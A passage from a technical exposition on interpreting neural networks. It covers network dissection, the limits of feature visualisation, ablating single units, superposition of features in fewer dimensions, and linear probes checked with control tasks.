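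Olah reports that, by the team's own count, it understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 units "quite well", with about 80% coverage of the early layers. The first five layers contain 1,056 units. If both figures use the same standard, the team understood some 850 units in those layers and only about a quarter of the units in later layers. The standard was also uneven, since the team studied a few families of units for months and many units for only a few minutes. Olah adds that some networks trained to play Atari games seem to mostly lack units with recognisable meanings.

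### Letting a program assign the labels

Network dissection avoids relying on a researcher's impression of each unit. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied it to a VGG-16 network that had learned to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each unit, they marked the positions where its activation was in its top 1%. A separate program marked where each of 1,825 concepts, such as "airplane" or "head", appeared in the same pictures. The score for a unit and a concept is the intersection over union:

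IoU = (area where both marks fall) / (area where at least one falls)

Bau and colleagues label each unit with its best-scoring concept and disregard scores below 4%. Units in the last convolutional layer, which has 512, matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit matched airplanes, although the training labels named only scenes, such as "airfield" and "runway". On a different set of pictures, a simple threshold on this unit's activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

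This unit's IoU was only 9.0%, which for two regions of equal size means that they share about a sixth of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects to similarly low scores in the original 2017 study, where even the best examples had an IoU of no more than 30% and most units scored below 4%. Scores are low partly because the unit's region always covers 1% of all positions, so a concept that covers 5% of them cannot score above 20%, however well the unit detects it. But a low score can also mean that the label is wrong, as with the whisker unit labelled "cat".

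Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, compared single units with random directions in the same layer, which together carry the same information as the units. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) also calls such directions "units", but here the word excludes them. The units matched human concepts better than the random directions did, so the matches are not just a product of the long list of concepts. Something about training therefore favours storing at least some features in single units.

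### Texture and shape

A unit that seems to detect dog heads might really detect fur. The experiments in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) make this more plausible. Networks and people saw pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another. For a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, ResNet-50, a standard residual network, assigned a probability of 63.9% to "Indian elephant", 26.4% to "indri" (a kind of lemur), and 9.6% to "black swan", leaving almost nothing for any kind of cat. People mostly went by shape in such tests.

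The network could have produced this result even if it had units for ears and whiskers. Suppose the imagined detector also had units for furry texture (f) and wrinkled grey skin (s), and chose between a cat score of e + w + 2f and an elephant score of 3s. For a cat with elephant skin, the cat score would be 2 and the elephant score 3, so the network would answer "elephant" even though its ear and whisker units were fully active. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it has such units, and then change them to measure how much they affect the answer.

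The preference for texture also depends on the training images. When Geirhos and Michaelis trained the same kind of network on a stylised version of ImageNet, it learned to rely on shape instead. A unit's meaning in one trained network therefore doesn't tell us what it would mean in the same design trained on other data. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that closely tracks an object. They argue that dog-head units are real object detectors, partly because the visualisations show the parts in roughly the right places and partly because of the weights.

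### How far to trust feature visualisation

Visualisations show what can activate a unit strongly, which may differ from what activates it in ordinary pictures. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether the two differ in InceptionV1. They chose units in the last layer because each stands for a known class. If the visualisation of the "cat" unit contains the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

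One study compared visualisations with photographs by measuring how similar their activations were in each layer. On its scale, 1 is the similarity of two photographs from the same class and 0 is that of two photographs from different classes. Visualisations scored close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers, where the visualisation of a cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of pizza or airplanes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

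The mismatch extended beyond the earliest layers, where one would expect some difference because visualisations have odd colours and repeated patterns. It also appeared in layers where other researchers had described detectors for parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. Their experiment covers only last-layer units and one way of making visualisations. A unit in an early layer, such as a curve detector, is far fewer steps from the pixels, so its visualisation has less room to mislead.

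Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary pictures. This matters more to an outside auditor than to a researcher who trained the network. Their mathematical argument applies more widely, because even a perfect visualisation shows only the input that activates a unit most, and perhaps also the one that activates it least. Suppose one ear unit outputs 1 for ideal ears and 0.9 for triangular road signs, and another outputs 1 for the same ears and 0.1 for the signs. Their visualisations could be identical, although only the second is a good ear detector.

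The proof shows that, in general, no method of interpreting a unit's highest and lowest points can guarantee a better prediction than the midpoint between them without further knowledge of the unit. Such a guarantee is impossible even for quite restricted kinds of function, and holds only for very simple ones, such as a straight-line function of a single number. The result means that visualisations of trained networks need support from other evidence, but it concerns the worst case and does not imply that most of them mislead. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, and always together with dataset examples. Olah and colleagues did combine the two.

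### Whether people can predict a unit's response

If people understand a unit, they should be able to predict which pictures activate it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with more than 1,900 online participants and 767 units from nine networks. A participant saw nine pictures that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least. The participant then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more, a task where guessing is right 50% of the time.

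For every network, people were right about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs, and less often when they were feature visualisations. This was true even for a network trained to resist small manipulations of its input, which researchers had expected to give clearer visualisations. Its visualisations helped more than those of the ordinary version, but photographs were still far more useful.

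None of the eight newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs were somewhat harder. More accurate networks weren't easier to interpret either. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt model with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. There were two reasons to hope this increase in scale would help. Bigger networks have more units, so they could give each feature its own, and training on more data tends to make networks' decisions more like people's.

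The 80% score also comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the ones in ImageNet that activated the unit most and least. A participant who noticed only that the examples contained dogs could pick the right photograph without knowing whether the unit responds to heads or fur. Zimmermann and colleagues report that performance fell sharply when they chose photographs with less extreme activations. The study gives no sign that units become readable simply because a network is larger, but its largest network is small by current standards, so much larger ones could differ.

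### Removing one unit at a time

Even a perfectly readable unit might be unimportant. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

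Morcos and colleagues then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's error rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the rise in error, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of this correlation came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective units again mattered no more than others. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that methods that focus on them, including feature visualisation, might be misleading.

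They set units to zero because replacing them with their average activation did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks. Zeroing did more damage for the constant unit c in the previous section, so neither method is always less damaging.

Class selectivity differs from readability. A curve detector can be easy to read and still have a class selectivity near 0, because objects of every class have curves. Morcos and colleagues point out that they did not measure selectivity for features and that their results might not extend to feature selectivity.

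Overall accuracy can also hide severe damage to a few classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained AlexNet, an older image network, to recognise 365 kinds of scene, then removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the overall figure by just 0.06 points.

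In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units were ones whose removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Some of this could be chance, because the researchers picked the worst-affected of 365 classes, each tested on 200 pictures. They therefore also removed random directions, which would show the same chance effects. Removing these did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing single units did, so the network had concentrated information about particular classes in particular units.

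The two studies' results are consistent. Zhou and colleagues also found that a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much overall accuracy fell when the unit was removed. But selectivity did predict the unit's largest effect on any one class. How well the unit matched a human concept also predicted this effect, though less strongly. The weaker relationship would make sense if a concept such as "bed" contributes to many kinds of scene. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly reports that some units matter to most classes, some to a few and some to none.

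### Small groups of units

Bau and colleagues removed small groups of units from their scene classifier. One test measured how well it could tell ski resorts from other scenes, where chance accuracy is 50%. The four most important units for this task, of the 512 in the last convolutional layer, responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
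| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 units hardly affected accuracy at choosing among all 365 scenes, which fell from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern extended beyond ski resorts. On average over all classes, removing a class's 20 most important units left 53.0% accuracy on that class, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training pictures and measured the damage on new ones, so they did not simply select units whose removal happened to hurt accuracy on the test pictures.

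These results come closest to the imagined cat detector. The network recognised a ski resort mainly by a few things a person would also name, and it failed without them. Units that mattered to many classes matched human concepts better than units that mattered to one class or none. An unreadable unit may therefore still be important for some class, so studying only the readable ones gives an incomplete account.

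Researchers can directly see the effect of a unit in networks that generate pictures. Bau and colleagues removed 20 units associated with trees from one that generates churches. More than half of the tree area disappeared, and the network filled in the parts of the buildings behind it. Activating 20 door units added doors to buildings, often where a window had been, but did not add any to the sky. These changes showed that the network used the units to represent trees and doors, and that later layers also used information about the surroundings.

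For language networks, earlier results are less consistent. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites one study in which removing units selective for grammatical and other linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective units. But when other researchers removed a well-known unit that tracks whether a product review is positive or negative, they found no clear effect.

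### Training networks to have less selective units

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes two limits of removing single units, both of which also apply to removing layers. Other units can compensate for the missing one, and the damage shows only what the trained network depends on. Removing several units together reduces the first problem. In one study that did this, according to the paper, selectivity appeared to be mildly beneficial.

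To test whether a network has to learn selective units at all, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training. They added a term for selectivity to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = prediction error − α × (average selectivity of the units)

If α is negative, selective units raise the loss, so training makes units less selective. A positive α has the opposite effect. The term did not apply to the output layer, which must distinguish the classes.

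Reducing selectivity did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it. A residual network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, normally had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With selectivity reduced to 0.22, its accuracy rose to 53.6%. At 0.12 it was about as accurate as the normal network, and below about 0.10 it was less accurate. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Increasing selectivity above normal reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting tested.

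*Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (Facebook AI, 2020), Leavitt and Morcos's summary of this work, adds that less selective networks coped better with blurred and noisy pictures but were more vulnerable to pictures deliberately altered to fool them. Leavitt and Morcos argue that if networks without cat units recognise cats equally well, researchers shouldn't try to understand networks by studying cat units.

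That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The imagined detector needs no separate whisker unit if it stores the mixtures a and b, but the original version still fails when its whisker unit is removed. Similarly, Leavitt and Morcos show that training can produce accurate networks with few class-selective units, while Bau and colleagues show that an ordinary network relies on some readable units. Anyone trying to understand the ordinary network therefore has good reason to study those units.

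The experiment also leaves open why ordinary training produces selective units. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) notes that Leavitt and Morcos hardly examined whether selectivity matters more at some stages of training. A network might benefit from selective units early in training and not need them later, and the finished network's accuracy would not show this.

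Another possibility is that the networks had only moved their selectivity from single units to directions, as the mixtures a and b do with ears and whiskers. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching each layer for its most selective direction. In most layers, that direction's selectivity also fell as they strengthened the penalty, so training had not merely redistributed the information. But in the last two convolutional layers, it stayed almost the same. Combining the units in those layers in the right way could still recover the information about classes, although the single units showed much less of it.

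## Why a layer's features do not line up with its units

A layer can represent ears and whiskers even if none of its units stands for either. This happens for two separate reasons. The network's design may not favor any particular set of axes, so nothing in training pushes each feature onto its own unit. Or the layer may represent more features than it has units, in which case no choice of axes could give every feature its own unit.

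### Rotating the cat detector

Suppose the second layer of the cat detector stores these two mixtures instead of e and w:

u₁ = 0.866e + 0.5w

u₂ = −0.5e + 0.866w

The coefficients are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, so the new units are the old axes rotated by that angle. If the next layer computes 1.366u₁ + 0.366u₂, the result is e + w, as before, so the network gives the same answer for every photograph.

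| Ears | Whiskers | u₁ | u₂ | Score | Score without u₂ | Score without u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.866 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.183 | −0.183 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.866 | 1 | 0.683 | 0.317 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.366 | 0.366 | 2 | 1.866 | 0.134 |

Each unit now responds to both features. The four values of u₁ in the table happen to differ, so someone who knew the code could identify both features from u₁ alone. This stops working once features take graded values, because a u₁ of 0.5 could then mean either clear whiskers and no ears, or faint ears (e = 0.58) and no whiskers. The two units together still determine both features, as with the earlier mixtures a and b.

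Removing single units from this network gives a misleading result. Without u₂, only the photograph with both features scores above the threshold of 1.5, so no decision changes. Without u₁, no score comes near 1.5 and the detector never finds a cat. Ears and whiskers are both necessary and equally important, but an experimenter might conclude that the layer holds one important property and one useless one. Removing u₁ has the larger effect because u₁ happens to lie only 15 degrees from the direction in which e + w grows fastest, which is halfway between ears and whiskers. To remove the ears alone, the experimenter has to subtract 0.866e from u₁ and add 0.5e to u₂. The network then fails just as the original did with e held at 0.

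### Where the axes are free

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a layer's axes privileged if something in the design makes them different from other directions. The residual stream of a transformer has no privileged axes. If we rotate the stream and apply the opposite rotation to all the weights that read from it, the model behaves identically. The design therefore does not force features onto the axes, and it gives no more reason to expect a meaning from the 412th number in the stream than from any other direction. Training could still favour some axes, because this argument covers only the design.

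A non-linear function that acts on each unit separately removes most of this freedom. If the rotated detector applied a ReLU (the function that turns negative values into zero) to u₁ and u₂, a picture with only ears would have a u₂ of 0 instead of −0.5 and a score of 1.183 instead of 1. The rotated network would therefore no longer compute the same scores as the original. One can still reorder or rescale such units, but not rotate them arbitrarily. Convolutional networks have units of this kind, as does the small layered network inside each transformer block.

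Privileged axes make training more likely to line features up with units. When Elhage and colleagues trained small networks with a ReLU on the intermediate layer and features that were often present, each unit represented a single feature. This fits the result of Zhou, Bau and colleagues, described earlier, that single units in image networks match human concepts better than random directions do. But when the features were rare, the same small networks had units that mixed several features.

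A rotation alone loses no information, because the ear and whisker directions stay at right angles and rotating back restores the original units. For this reason, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) does not count a rotated layer as being in superposition, however mixed its units look. Its definition requires that the feature directions overlap and that a decoder can still recover the features.

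### Three features in two dimensions

Overlap becomes unavoidable when a layer has more features than dimensions. Suppose two units have to store three features, whiskers (w), headlights (h) and sails (s), and that each feature gets a direction of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two:

| Feature | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 1 | 0 |
| Headlights | −0.5 | 0.866 |
| Sails | −0.5 | −0.866 |

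The activation is the sum of the directions of the features that are present. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies the activation by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the products. If the picture shows only whiskers, the reading is 1 for whiskers and −1/2 for each of the other two features. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so the layer recovers all three features exactly.

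If whiskers and headlights are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.866), and the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The ReLU again removes the false sails reading, but whiskers and headlights each read half of what they should. Such disturbance between overlapping features is called interference. If all three features are present in equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as for a picture with none of them, so no decoder can tell the two pictures apart.

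How much this interference matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of three features is present in 5% of pictures, independently of the others, then 14.3% of pictures contain at least one and 0.73% contain two or more. Interference therefore affects about 5% of the pictures that contain any feature. If each feature were present in half of the pictures, interference would affect 57% of those that contain any.

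No rotation can align this layer's features with its units, because three directions in a plane cannot each have their own axis. Removing parts of the layer is also less clean than in the rotated detector. Setting the second unit to zero leaves whiskers intact but makes headlights and sails indistinguishable. Setting the first unit to zero erases the whisker direction but also lowers the reading for headlights alone from 1 to 0.75. Without superposition, a researcher could find one feature's direction, remove it and search what remains. Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition rules this out, because removing one feature's direction also removes part of the others.

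### Why rare features can share

The triangle is an arrangement that training actually finds. Elhage and colleagues gave small networks a list of n artificial features, forced it through a layer with fewer dimensions, and trained the networks to rebuild the list. Each feature was absent with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Some features also counted more than others in the error. If x is the list of features and each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature, the rebuilt list is

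x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where WᵀW contains all the overlaps between directions and b is a bias for each feature.

With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features when they were rarer. When the features were always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

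The same network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. For such a linear network, the error is roughly

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |vᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ)²

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, Iᵢ is its importance, and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum is the cost of failing to store features and the second is the cost of interference. In a linear network, the interference from an extra feature always costs at least as much as storing it gains. The ReLU changes this balance because negative interference costs nothing when only one feature is present. A negative bias can also cancel small positive interference, although it makes the true readings somewhat too small.

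The benefit of sharing a dimension depends on how rare the features are. Shi and colleagues work through a case in which a layer uses one dimension to store the difference between two features, each either 0 or 1. A positive value means the first feature is present, and a negative value means the second is. The code fails only when both are present, because the difference is then 0 and the decoder reports neither. If each feature has probability p, the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always reporting the other as absent gives an error of p. At p = 5%, the errors are 0.005 and 0.05, so sharing reduces the error tenfold. Sharing stops being better at p = 50%.

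Elhage and colleagues found that as a feature's rarity and importance varied, the network switched abruptly from dropping it to having it share a dimension, or from sharing to giving it a dimension of its own. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the main results.

### Many features in many dimensions

Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which makes sharing much cheaper. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with d. If n directions of length 1 share d dimensions, the largest overlap between any two must be at least

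√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

For three directions in a plane, this gives 1/2, so the triangle is the best possible arrangement. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, it gives 0.03. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about the same amount, but with so many pairs, some will overlap considerably more.

Suppose ten features are present in such a layer. Each absent feature then picks up ten contributions of about 0.03, some positive and some negative, which typically add up to about 0.1. A small negative bias would usually remove this interference and leave the present features close to 1. But if 1,000 features were present at once, the interference would be about as large as the signal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same two conditions for superposition to work, that few features are active on any one input and that the network can tolerate small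 errors. Rare features are therefore the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions that overlap less with others.

A layer has room for exponentially many directions, but it cannot necessarily use exponentially many features. Elhage and colleagues use results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists from few measurements, to show that n features, each present with probability p, need at least on the order of n p log(1/p) dimensions. For a given p, the limit on the number of features therefore grows only in proportion to the layer's width. But making the features ten times rarer, by lowering p from 5% to 0.5%, raises that limit almost sixfold.

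Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, proved limits on how many active features a ReLU readout of the kind above can identify exactly, if each feature is simply present or absent. When the active features are a random selection, the readout can succeed with up to about d/log n of them. If it must work for every possible combination, the limit is about √d, even with the best arrangement of directions. For a fixed list of features, a layer four times as wide could thus handle about four times as many random active features, but only about twice as many in the worst case. This is because random contributions partly cancel, while in the worst case they all add in the same direction.

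In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) calculated how much superposition can reduce the error. They replaced the ReLU with an odd power such as t³, which shrinks small values much more than large ones. Let p be the probability that a feature is active and d the number of units in the layer. For sufficiently rare features, the best code without overlaps reduces the error by an amount of order pd, and the best code with overlaps reduces it by pd³. The layer then performs as though it had room for about d³ features instead of d. Their proof assumes equally important, independent features, and their bounds don't determine the exact benefit when features are more common.

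### What a decoder can recover

Interference does not always destroy information. When whiskers and headlights each read 1/2 in the three-feature example, a decoder that assumes at most two features are active can still recover the correct values, because only one combination of two or fewer directions, in positive amounts, gives the activation (0.5, 0.866). Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with red, green and blue as directions 120 degrees apart. A two-dimensional code identifies any colour that mixes at most two of them, but once all three are allowed, a dark red and a light salmon have the same code.

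In the example with two features in one dimension, the ReLU decoder becomes almost perfect as the features become rare. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear decoder explains only half the variation in either feature, however rare they are, because the stored number varies equally with both. A linear decoder can therefore do badly on a feature that the layer stores well.

Shi and colleagues report that Garg and colleagues (2026) proved that, for a single linear map to recover every combination of k active features to within a fixed error, the layer's width must grow nearly as k². For a decoder that searches for the few features whose directions add up to the activation, the width needs to grow only as k, apart from logarithmic factors. Going from 10 to 100 active features would then take about 100 times the width for the linear map and about 10 times for the search. But the search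 takes many steps, while the next layer of a network computes only a weighted sum and a simple non-linear function, so it may be unable to recover features that a researcher can find by searching.

### Computing costs more than storing

An intermediate layer also has to produce new features for the layers after it. The cat detector computes "ears AND whiskers", and a larger network may need many such combinations. According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 that computing features in superposition can take far more width than storing them.

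If only a few features are active at a time, the width needed to store n of them grows as log n. The lower bound on the width needed to compute them comes from counting possible networks. If a design must be able to produce a million AND combinations in any order, depending on how its weights are set, the weights must contain the roughly 18 million bits needed to specify the order. A single layer with m inputs and m outputs has m² weights, so at one bit per weight, m must be at least about 4,300. In general, m must grow at least as fast as √(n log n). Going from a million features to a trillion would double the width needed to store them but increase the width needed to compute them more than a thousandfold. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to this minimum when at most two inputs are active.

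The bound applies to a design that must handle a whole family of tasks, and a network built for one fixed task may need less. Hänni and colleagues (2024) described such a network, which computes the AND of every pair of features. Each unit receives a random selection of the features and has a bias of −1, so it turns on only when at least two of its features are present. A later layer detects whether ears and whiskers are both present by averaging the units that receive both. Other pairs also turn on some of these units, but rarely many at once if few features are active. The proof holds for extremely large networks. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, one factor in its width formula is about 25 billion.

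Small networks can sometimes learn to compute in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 units to output the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two units per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 units would cover only 20 features. When the features were rare enough, training instead produced units that each worked on several features.

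Shi and colleagues review later experiments with less straightforward results. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 units to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and the error was lower than if the network had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the training target also mixed the features together, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the task without the mixing. The network again handled half the features and dropped the others when training minimised the squared error, but it handled all 100 when training minimised the fourth power of the error, which weights large errors more heavily. Each feature then used five to seven units, and each unit served 10 to 12 features. Whether a network learns to share its units among all the features can therefore depend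 on the error measure used in training.

### How far this applies to trained networks

The theory starts from a known list of features, which nobody has for a real network. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and they suspect that the pentagons and other neat shapes come partly from the artificial set-up.

Several observations fit this explanation. In InceptionV1, mixed units are more common in later layers, where features tend to be more specific and therefore rarer. The unit that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars combines things that seldom appear together. The small networks also contained units that responded strongly to one feature and weakly to several others. Such a unit seems to have a single meaning if one checks only the inputs that activate it most. Researchers have found units like this in language models.

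More direct evidence is hard to get. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found units in the early layers of language models that respond to a particular compound word and also to unrelated word sequences. For one compound, the summed activations of three such units separated it almost perfectly from the other word combinations observed. Shi and colleagues note that Gurnee and colleagues took this as a sign of superposition but did not try to show that the layer held more features than units. Liu and colleagues (2025) compared how a language model's error falls with its width against a toy model, which predicts that error is proportional to 1/width. The predicted exponent is therefore 1, and the fitted exponent was 0.91. But they treated each token as a feature and examined only the last step, which turns vectors into scores for tokens, so the match is only weak evidence about the intermediate layers.

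Mixed units alone are weak evidence of superposition, because they also arise in layers with at least as many units as features. In the networks of this kind that Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied, again as Shi and colleagues describe, the random starting weights sometimes placed two features on the same unit, and training with noise or a penalty that favours sparse activations kept them there. A rotation can also mix units. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much of the mixing in a trained network comes from superposition and how much from these other causes.

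If a layer's features are merely rotated relative to its units, researchers can look for better axes, as many as there are units. If the features are in superposition, researchers need more directions than there are units, which they try to learn with sparse autoencoders.

### Features on curves and in several dimensions

In all the examples so far, each feature has one direction, and its strength is the distance along it. Some properties do not fit this format. According to Shi and colleagues, Engels and colleagues found that language models store days of the week and months on circles in two-dimensional planes. Copying the part of an activation that lies in such a plane from one prompt to another changed the models' answers on two calendar tasks, so the models used that part to answer.

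On an ideal circle, neighbouring days of the week are about 51 degrees apart, and moving three days ahead is a turn of 154 degrees. The overlap of 0.62 between neighbours reflects how close Monday is to Tuesday, compared with Thursday, and a model can use this structure to calculate with dates. The same overlap would seem like bad interference if one treated the days as seven separate features.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why features share dimensions. "Marine biology" and "abstract algebra" might share them only to save space, because the two topics rarely occur together. Days of the week might share them because they are related. The directions alone may not show which reason applies. In an invented example from the paper, rock, paper and scissors lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, the same arrangement as whiskers, headlights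 and sails, but the rock, paper and scissors triangle reflects the rules of the game. A method that returns only a list of separate directions loses that structure. Ivanov and colleagues propose also recording which features share a subspace, and prove for toy models that this can recover the shapes described above.

Researchers disagree about what the circles are. Shi and colleagues point out that ordinary one-direction features can also form a circle if they tend to occur together and the layer compresses them. The copying experiment doesn't settle this, because it replaced the contents of the whole plane at once and would have changed the answers either way. In a model that performs a counting task, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that the activation moves along a non-circular curve as the count rises. A list of separate directions can only approximate this curve in steps, with each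 direction covering a range of counts.

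## Probes: finding a chosen property in a layer, and erasing it

When no single unit in a layer represents whiskers, a researcher can use labelled photographs to search for a direction that represents them, usually by training a small classifier called a probe to detect this one property. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable, meaning it can be predicted from the layer's activations. To test whether the network uses the property, researchers try to erase it and see what changes, but a common erasure method leaves the information in place.

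### How a linear probe works

Suppose we have 10,000 photographs, each marked as showing whiskers or not. We run the trained network on all of them without changing its weights, and save one layer's activation h for each photograph. A linear probe then computes

p = σ(v·h + c)

The vector v is a list of weights, one per unit, so v·h is a weighted sum of the units' values. The constant c shifts this sum, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns the result into a probability. Gradient descent adjusts only v and c until p is close to 1 for photographs with whiskers and close to 0 for the rest. We then measure the probe's accuracy on new photographs. For a property with more than two values, the probe has a separate list of weights for each value.

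In the rotated cat detector, the weights v = (0.5, 0.866) give a sum, 0.5u₁ + 0.866u₂, that is 1 for every photograph with whiskers and 0 for every photograph without them, whether or not there are ears. The probe can learn these weights from the labels alone, so the researcher does not need to know how the units were rotated.

The probe would be just as accurate if we deleted the layers after the probed one, so its success cannot show that those layers use the property. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, found information in Llama-3.1-8B that the model seems not to use. In a typical prompt, a conference runs from January 13 to March 13, which is as long as the time from May 13 to a date the model had to complete. The model must find the gap between the first two months and add it to the third.

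Arora and colleagues varied the three months independently and split the last token's activation into parts that depend on one month, on a pair, or on all three. In the middle layers, the part for each pair was clearly organised by the gap between its two months. Subtracting the part for the first two months sharply lowered accuracy around layers 15 to 17, but subtracting the part for either other pair barely changed it. Control experiments suggested that this organisation can arise just because two months appear in the same prompt. A probe for the gap between the second and third months would therefore probably succeed, although the model does not seem to need that gap. The researchers changed only the last token's activation at one layer, so the model might have recomputed some of what they removed.

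### Checking whether the probe did the work

A probe with many weights can memorise its training examples, so high accuracy may reflect the probe's capacity rather than the information in the layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. These tags follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

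They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With an intermediate layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With an intermediate layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes find parts of speech equally well, but the one with 1,000 units learns random labels almost as well, so its result is weak evidence about how ELMo stores grammar. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal. If our whisker photographs showed the same few hundred animals many times, a similar control would give each animal a random label.

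The control can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to extract from the first layer, which would make memorising easier there.

This explanation also points to a weakness of control tasks, since a probe's success on random tags depends partly on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that such success is due to the probe alone. Its own method extracts the property by prompting the model, and it reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, only 19.8 percentage points below its accuracy on real ones. Judged by that gap, its selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic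 Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring roughly how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure counts the effort of learning the labels as well as the final accuracy and, unlike selectivity, does not require researchers to tune the probe's settings.

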